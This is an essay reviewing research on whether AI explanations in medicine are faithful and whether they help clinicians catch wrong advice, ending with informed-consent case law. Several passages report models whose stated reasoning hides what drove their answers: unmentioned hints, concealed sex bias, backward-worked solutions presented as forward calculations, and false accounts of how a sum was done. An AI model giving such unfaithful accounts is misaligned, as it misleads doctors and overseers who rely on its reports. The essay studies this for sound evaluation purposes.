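Removing cited facts can't reveal a fact that the rationale left out. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues test every concept in a question, whether or not the model mentions it. A second language model lists the concepts, such as the patient's age or a test result, and rewrites the question with one of them missing. The researchers then ask the tested model each version 50 times.

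Let p(y) be how often the model gives answer y to the original question, and q(y) how often it gives that answer when the concept is missing. The concept's real effect is

causal effect = sum over answers y of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

Suppose a model recommends outpatient therapy 80% of the time and admission 20% of the time, and the split becomes 50–50 when the researchers remove the patient's mental state from the case. The effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.22. If the split doesn't change, the effect is 0. Because the measure uses frequencies, it can detect a fact that changes how likely an answer is without reversing the answer.

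A concept's stated effect is the share of the model's explanations that present it as a reason. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the real and stated effects of all its concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their real influence. A score of 0 means the real and stated effects are unrelated, and a negative score means the explanations tend to mention the concepts that mattered less.

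On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30. With so few questions, these scores are too imprecise to rank the models (the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59).

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses during cheerleading practice. She insists that she is fat, and she refuses intravenous fluids and then hospital meals. The question asks how doctors should manage her condition in the long term. These were Claude's results for three of the concepts:

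| Concept | Real effect on the answer | Explanations that gave it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor who read these explanations would think the advice relied heavily on the patient's blood pressure and pulse, and might wrongly reject it on learning that the ambulance crew had misread the pulse.

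The vital signs may have had such a small effect because other facts in the question also suggest an eating disorder. But that overlap can't explain the result for the patient's mental state. Removing that information changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept did, and no explanation mentioned it. Omissions like this one are the strongest evidence that medical rationales can be unfaithful.

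The method can also reveal hidden bias. In an example outside medicine, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the candidate now described as a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex. On the medical questions, the two GPT models' explanations seldom mentioned demographic facts, and those facts seldom affected the answers, but there were only thirty exam questions, far too few to rule out bias in hospital use.

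### Adding a hint

A researcher who plants a cue in a question knows what to look for in the model's explanation. Afolabi and colleagues added a sentence to their 100 questions that named one option as correct. The models chose that option almost every time when the hint was right. When it was wrong, ChatGPT still chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but that didn't stop Claude from following it. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle mentions.

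The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as information from the user. But clinicians give hints too, such as "I think this is migraine. Do you agree?" If the model agrees because of that hint but lists only the patient's symptoms as its reasons, the doctor will probably take the answer as an independent second opinion and so count their own guess twice.

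Subtler cues had little effect. The researchers showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then asked a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. According to Barez and colleagues, a similar trick had cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. Later models may be more resistant, or the medical questions may have been easier.

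Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 questions that people had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, but the laypeople rated them about equally. These ratings measure the quality and plausibility of the answers, not whether the models' stated reasons were their actual reasons.

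The best-known hint experiment used general questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint and looked only at cases where a hint had changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

Chen and colleagues measured how often models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used to answer questions. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints. The models learned to use the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

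In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The rates ranged from 40% to 90%, with no clear advantage for larger models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The scoring method also made a large difference. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, 97% of the rationales counted as faithful under a method that accepted any mention of the professor, but 54% did under one that required the reasoning to depend on the professor's opinion.

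A clinical product that shows doctors only the final answer would hide many of the model's acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Asking the model what influenced its answer is not a reliable remedy. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, cite research in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to their instructions would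 affect their answers.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have replaced all the commercial models in these experiments with stronger ones. Greater ability doesn't guarantee more faithful reasons. A newer DeepSeek model scored 90% in Young's test, well above DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o's reasons were no more faithful than GPT-3.5's on Matton and colleagues' medical questions.

### Incomplete reasons and false reasons

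Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps and not on something unstated, the text includes every critical factor, and the reasoning is sound. They don't require the text to describe every internal calculation.

They believe that many researchers ignore this problem. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, they classified 217 as depending on it to reveal how a model works. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers.

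In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that a rationale can omit something without being false. Any short account of a very large calculation has to leave things out. A hint might also affect the answer by changing which facts the model considers, and the rationale might report those facts accurately.

They tested this by separating the hint from the reasoning it had produced. First, the model reasoned about a question that included a hint. The researchers then put that reasoning next to the same question without the hint and measured how likely the model was to choose the hinted answer:

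indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and the hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the original reasoning)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, it changed the answer partly through the written reasoning in all three small models tested, even when that reasoning didn't mention the professor. Larger models showed the same effect in several settings, but not all.

Their other argument is less convincing. They generated many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If n rationales accompany changed answers and c of them mention the hint, that chance is

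faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 attempts, the chance for one model rose to nearly 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the reasoning was often merely incomplete. But if only 10% of rationales mention a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is already 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A doctor usually reads one rationale, so the relevant figure is the 10%.

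They also point out that for less obvious hints, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention, and argue that this distinguishes real unfaithfulness from incompleteness. But a very low rate of mentions would produce much the same result. If one rationale in 1,000 mentions the hint, 16 attempts raise the chance of a mention to only about 1.6%. The automated judge that looked for mentions was also unreliable, as only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Still, their experiments show that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false.

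How much an omission matters to a clinician depends on what is missing. Suppose a referral letter says "probably migraine" and the model diagnoses migraine. Its stated reasoning cites the patient's age and sensitivity to light, but omits her stiff neck and the letter's suggestion. The age and sensitivity to light may have contributed to the answer, but the doctor doesn't learn that the letter steered the model towards it, and so has no reason to ask again without the letter. Zaman and Srivastava could fairly call this rationale incomplete rather than unfaithful, but the danger to the patient is the same.

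Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. If so, a strong model's medical reasoning may look less faithful on exam questions, which it can often answer without much working, than it would on difficult cases. Nobody has yet tested this properly on long patient records.

### Feature scores and heat maps

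Models that use tables of measurements often come with a score for each input. SHAP, a common method for producing such scores, handles overlapping evidence better than removing a single input does, because it averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the meningitis example, each of the five signs would get a fifth of the credit. Real models have too many inputs for the full calculation, so software usually approximates it. Afolabi and colleagues add that such scores show which inputs mattered but not what the model has learned about them. A doctor who saw a high score for asthma, for instance, wouldn't know that the model had learned about asthma from patients who were sent straight to intensive care.

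Heat maps are meant to do the same for images. The comparison in which they were worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays didn't test whether they were faithful. If a network relies on a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray, a faithful map should highlight the marker and not the lung.

A better test is to replace a trained network's learned values with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and see whether the maps change. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018, some methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied this test and several others to eight methods on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one. Maps may still give a developer a useful clue, for example if they repeatedly highlight the marker, but a single map is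 weak evidence of why the network classified a particular patient as ill.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test more than its inputs and outputs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes one method, circuit tracing. Researchers first build a replacement model that imitates the original but splits its activity into many "features", some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then draw a graph of how the features affect each other on the way to the next word:

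influence of one feature on another = activity of the first × strength of the connection between them

Anthropic used this method in 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about a pregnant patient, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts. Asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, the model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. In the graph, the words in the question connected to that symptom through features for pre-eclampsia. If the model had merely associated the words with the symptom, the connections would have been direct. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fitted its alternative diagnosis of a bile duct or gallbladder problem.

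This is stronger evidence than blanking out a sentence would provide, because the researchers changed the suspected diagnosis inside the model without changing the patient's symptoms. They found an intermediate step that made medical sense and affected the answer.

Tracing can also expose a false account. Anthropic's researchers found that the same model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with remembered patterns. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution looked like a forward calculation, but tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value.

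The graph describes the replacement model and only approximates the original, so researchers follow it with experiments on the original, such as suppressing a feature. This work is slow, and a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can't do it. The pre-eclampsia result also comes from one question put to a model that Anthropic has since replaced. In their review of clinical tests, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had tested stated reasoning against a model's internal activity in this way.

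### When the formula is the explanation

This uncertainty doesn't arise when a model is simple enough for its formula to serve as the rationale, as in the readable models Rudin recommends. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a hypothetical urgent-care clinic that adds up points for patients with chest pain and sends anyone with two or more to a cardiologist the same day. If an abnormal ECG and a raised troponin are worth two points each, a patient with both has four.

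If a researcher removed the troponin result, the patient would still have two points and would still see the cardiologist, so a removal test would class the troponin as unnecessary. But without any experiment, the staff can see the troponin's two points in the total and work out that the decision would change only if both results were normal.

In the same imagined clinic, the managers later add a chatbot. When a nurse changes the troponin result from "pending" to "elevated", the chatbot's explanation changes too, but it doesn't show how the new result affected the decision. The scenario is hypothetical, but hospitals could easily create the same problem by having a language model explain a simple score. The doctor would then be reading a different rationale from the score's exact one. Displaying the score's points next to the chatbot's explanation would let the doctor see when the two disagree.

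## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Developers often defend explanations as a safety measure, arguing that a doctor who sees the reasons for advice is more likely to notice when it is wrong. Even an unfaithful explanation could help if it made the doctor look at the patient again. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without explanations, and measuring how well they handle it.

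### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

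| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of those mammograms may have been harder to grade anyway, so automation bias doesn't necessarily explain all of these errors.

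Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations unchanged for the rest. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

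Physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points across all six cases, but only three of the cases contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial didn't compare flawed advice with none.

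*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the research on AI and clinical reasoning and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. This evidence doesn't establish how large the effect of automation bias is or how long it lasts.

In 2026, Qazi's group also ran a trial of nudges with 72 physicians. A nudge changes how software presents a choice without removing options, for example by putting a warning next to a doubtful diagnosis. But if a system is usually right, a general warning that makes physicians reject right and wrong advice at the same rate will do more harm than good, as unselective review does.

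### Heat maps that could have exposed a bias

An explanation might do better than a general warning because it differs from case to case. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment in JAMA with 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. They saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays as explanations.

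Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result is discouraging because clinicians could have seen from the maps that something was wrong. Some maps highlighted areas with little bearing on the diagnosis, such as bone instead of lung. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could have this kind of bias, so they may not have realised what the odd maps meant. A heat map also can't express a reason like "because she is 82", which a clinician would find much easier to reject if it were written out.

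### Written reasons for wrong diagnoses

The written explanations that researchers have tested weren't as revealing. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge whether an AI system's finding was present on a chest X-ray. The participants had learned to read X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each saw 20 X-rays with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

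When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. They liked the written explanations best. They thought the system with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the findings in both.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with it if they read a mostly correct written explanation than if they saw none. An explanation can describe a real shadow on the lung accurately but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who looks for the shadow will find it, just as the doctor who checked the apixaban patient's record found that every claim about his bleed was true.

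Heat maps and text together gave the best results when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, making participants 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. But a doctor can't know in advance whether the explanation and the advice match in quality, and averaged over all the X-rays, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. Participants also took longer with explanations, spending 43 seconds on an X-ray with both kinds and 36 seconds without an explanation.

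*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

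| What lay people saw with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written reasons seem to have made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence for this is moderate. If written reasons did not affect how people handled wrong advice, a gap as large as the one between 21.1 and 14.6 would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. A test of whether written reasons widened the gap between right and wrong advice gave a clearer result, with a corresponding probability of about 3%.

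Whether this extra persuasion helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If that fraction is a, then

average change in accuracy = a × gain when right − (1 − a) × loss when wrong

When the AI is right in ten of 12 cases, written reasons raise accuracy by about 7.7 points, compared with about 4.7 for the confidence score alone. Written reasons raise accuracy more than the score alone as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people would respond to a less accurate system in the same way. So an explanation that makes people worse at rejecting errors can still raise their average accuracy. But the average counts all mistakes equally. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and people became hardly any better at identifying melanoma, where a mistake can be fatal.

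### Reasons from a model that didn't make the diagnosis

In this experiment, Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier to make the diagnosis. They then gave the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, and instructed it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached it, so the written reasons could match the real ones only by luck. The instructions also told GPT-4V to list only reasons, so it could not dispute the diagnosis.

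When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V therefore generated an explanation supporting the wrong answer. In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's supporting explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That was a fair description of the mole, and asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma.

The experiment therefore shows how plausible reasons affect readers when those reasons are unconnected to the model's own, but it can't show whether the classifier's real reasons would have been safer. The heat maps did come from the classifier, and they did less damage when it was wrong, but they were also harder to understand and less persuasive.

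### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list of options. On their own, they gave the right answer first only 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

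The physicians' accuracy is weak evidence that they rejected the AI's wrong advice, because few of their diagnoses were right to begin with. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is ringworm, the AI calls it eczema, and it is really Lyme disease. If the physician switches to eczema, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. The number of physicians who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been a better measure.

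Written reasons added 17.7 points to the physicians' accuracy, compared with 25.8 for a diagnosis and confidence score alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best without an explanation, but chance could account for the eight-point difference. Written reasons did seem to make physicians' confidence follow their accuracy more closely, which helps them know when to ask for a second opinion. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

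### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable result for written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 US radiologists worked on 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

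| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

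The last column gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors.

The table doesn't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They did much better than those shown a list of five possible diagnoses, but that difference may have more to do with the lists than with the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

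The groups also received different advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. The step-by-step group received the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the group with little or no explanation. One extra right diagnosis in 20 could raise a radiologist's score by up to five points, and the two groups differed by only 7.2 points. The effect could be larger if the cases GPT-4 got right in the step-by-step format were ones that radiologists found harder.

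Spitzer and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage. Second, they compared only cases in which the diagnoses and explanations were all correct, or all incorrect, in every format. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these cases when shown step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% when shown five diagnoses, and 89.6% when shown little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in this comparison. The high scores suggest that the advice in the matched cases was mostly right, so we can learn little from them about how radiologists handle errors.

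GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so a doctor who accepted every step-by-step diagnosis would have done better than the radiologists. The radiologists followed its correct diagnoses more than 90% of the time, but the ones they rejected outweighed the errors they corrected.

### Explanations that doctors had helped to write

Treatment decisions raise a further problem, because developers may adjust an explanation until doctors agree with it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, worked on a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They used a relative of SHAP that gives credit to pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Doctors reviewed the resulting explanations, and the researchers turned the doctors' objections into constraints. In simplified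 form, the program looks for the explanation with the smallest value of

mismatch with the model + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

where λ sets how strongly the constraints count. Junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with the finished system. Senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, though both groups became more confident.

The second term can make an explanation less faithful. Suppose the network has learned something odd, and a high blood sugar reading lowers its recommended dose by 2 units. Medical knowledge says that a high reading should never lower the dose. Let e be the effect that the explanation reports, and suppose the program squares both the mismatch and the conflict. For negative values of e, it minimises

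(e + 2)² + λe²

which gives e = −2 / (1 + λ). With λ set to 9, the explanation reports a reduction of only 0.2 units. The doctor sees almost nothing strange, but the network still lowers the dose by 2 units.

The constraints may sometimes correct mistakes in the explanation method, making the explanation more faithful. In He and colleagues' main test of correctness, three diabetes specialists judged whether each factor, its direction and its size made medical sense. This measures plausibility, so the test couldn't show whether the constraints had made the explanation more faithful or only more plausible. Herman's warning about grading explanations by people's reactions applies here.

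### Watching doctors' eyes in intensive care

Doctors can also reject bad advice without using the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians chose initial doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to treat sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation and four explanations on a screen. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

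The physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm. The physicians rated the explanations as useful, but those who rated an explanation highly didn't look at it more.

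The physicians mostly seem to have recognised the unsafe noradrenaline doses. Their final doses differed from the recommendation by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when it was unsafe and by 0.04 when it was safe. The researchers had deliberately made the unsafe recommendations extreme, so an experienced physician could judge the dose without reading an explanation.

Each patient's case came with the same four explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't have helped physicians much in telling which it was. The experiment shows where physicians look when advice seems dangerous, but it doesn't test whether a good explanation would have helped them.

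### Expertise

These experiments probably disagree largely because their participants differed in expertise. An experienced doctor usually has an answer in mind and can compare the AI's reasons with it. A lay person, or a doctor outside their own field, may have to form an opinion from those reasons. This fits the mammography results and the experiment in which wrong risk estimates misled junior radiology residents much more than advanced ones.

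Xu and colleagues' evidence on this point is weaker than it looks because their measure of deference partly reflects skill. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was right only when the AI was right. By that measure, medical students were more deferential than physicians doing the same task, and the most deferential people were also the least accurate without AI. But a doctor can meet the definition without ever copying the AI. If the AI is wrong on two photographs, a physician who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time has a 0.885², or about 78%, chance of being wrong on both. Less skilled people would be wrong on both even more often.

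If expertise protects patients, hospitals also need to know whether using AI weakens it. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began using software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. When they later worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

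### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some made their own diagnosis first. Others saw the AI's from the start and later reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Among physicians who received written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Columbia DBMI, the university department where Xu works, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance. But after adjustment for other differences between participants, the difference between the two orders could be due to chance for both physicians and lay people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

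Zewe reports a suggestion that software require users to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a first impression, and had little effect afterwards. Committing first may therefore protect doctors against wrong advice but also make them less likely to accept right advice. It is more likely to help when the doctor is about as accurate as the system or knows something the system doesn't. If the system is much more accurate, committing first could cause more misdiagnoses than it prevents.

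### The means to check

Readers also need some way to test the explanation. Lay people couldn't easily tell whether a mole's border was irregular enough to suggest melanoma, so a confident sentence about the border was hard for them to dispute. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, clinicians did better with explanations based on similar cases or recognisable medical concepts. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. Many of the studies were small, and the review treats any with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

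Even a checkable explanation can fail if it only supports the AI's answer. The four confirmed examples in Solomon and colleagues' X-ray experiment didn't help doctors when the AI was wrong. The evidence cards in the eye-tracking study of verifiable explanations made people look at the X-ray more without clearly improving their decisions. A doctor who is about to accept a wrong diagnosis needs to see the evidence against it. None of the written explanations that Xu and colleagues tested would have provided this, because GPT-4V had to write a justification for whatever diagnosis it was given.

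### A trial of faithfulness itself

None of these experiments varied the faithfulness of an explanation while keeping its plausibility the same:

- Kayser and colleagues varied how clinically correct the explanations were, and they say explicitly that this is different from faithfulness.
- Xu and colleagues compared kinds of explanation that differed in form and in how convincing they were.
- Spitzer and colleagues changed the format, and the accuracy of the advice changed with it.
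- Nagendran and colleagues invented the AI system, so there was no model for the explanations to describe.
- The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment looked stranger when the model was biased, so their plausibility changed too.

Shuffling explanations between patients wouldn't solve the problem. The shuffled explanations would be unfaithful, but they would often also include facts that were plainly untrue of the patient.

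A better trial could keep the explanation the same and change the model behind it. Suppose two models both give a man with an infection an 18% risk of needing intensive care. The first relies on his low blood pressure, while the second relies on his kidney function and doesn't use his blood pressure. Doctors are assigned to one model or the other, but all of them read the same sentence: "The risk is 18% mainly because his blood pressure is low." The explanation is equally plausible in both groups but faithful only to the first model.

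The doctors then learn that the cuff was faulty and that the man's pressure is normal. For the first model, the corrected risk is 8%. For the second it is 16%, because normal blood pressure is only slightly reassuring once the model has taken account of his kidneys. If doctors admit patients whose risk is above 10%, the man should go home under the first model and stay under the second. The doctors have all read the same thing, so about the same proportion in each group will send him home. If that proportion is u, then

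wrong decisions with the faithful explanation = 1 − u

wrong decisions with the unfaithful explanation = u

If 80% of doctors adjust for the faulty reading, the faithful explanation leads to wrong decisions 20% of the time and the unfaithful one 80% of the time. If only 30% adjust, the unfaithful explanation does less harm, because most doctors ignore it. The trial would measure how often doctors use an explanation in this way, which nobody can work out from the models alone. A hospital could often enter the correct blood pressure and run the model again, so the trial should include facts that the software can't accept, such as a relative's account of how the patient has changed.

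In simpler decisions, two groups of doctors who see the same advice and the same explanation, and learn nothing new, have no basis for deciding differently. A faithful explanation can help them reject wrong advice at that moment only if it reads differently from an unfaithful one. It might sound odd, as "because the nurse drew the blood at 03:10" would have in the case of the woman with chest pain. This design removes that warning by keeping plausibility fixed.

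Researchers would therefore need a second trial in which the plausibility of the explanations could vary. One group of doctors would see a model's reasons, including the strange ones, reported as accurately as possible. Another group would see polished reasons for the same advice. The trial could use explanations from the insulin system by He and colleagues, who explained the same network before and after adding medical constraints. The researchers would have to count how often each group rejected right advice as well as wrong advice, because a model can be right for reasons that sound strange.

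Either trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose that doctors follow wrong advice 30% of the time and a better explanation would reduce this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290

decisions on wrong advice, and more if the same doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the 23 radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning faced four wrong diagnoses each, or 92 such decisions in all.

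## What informed consent requires

The patient has to decide too, and may ask why the doctor recommends one treatment over another. Informed consent means that the patient agrees to care voluntarily, after learning what matters to the choice. Most of the rules on what doctors must tell patients come from court cases about risks and alternatives that doctors hadn't mentioned, and those cases didn't involve AI.

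### Risks and alternatives

Jerry Canterbury was paralysed after spinal surgery and sued because his surgeon hadn't warned him of that risk. At the time, most American courts asked only whether a doctor had disclosed what other doctors usually disclosed. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected that rule because it let the medical profession decide what patients had a right to know. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. Doctors must explain the treatment's hazards, the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

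The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician didn't tell her that the baby's shoulders had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck during a vaginal birth, because the obstetrician thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable patient would care about, as well as those they should know their particular patient would care about. It added that a percentage alone can't determine whether a risk must be disclosed. A small risk of losing the sight in one eye, for instance, matters more to someone who is already blind in the other.

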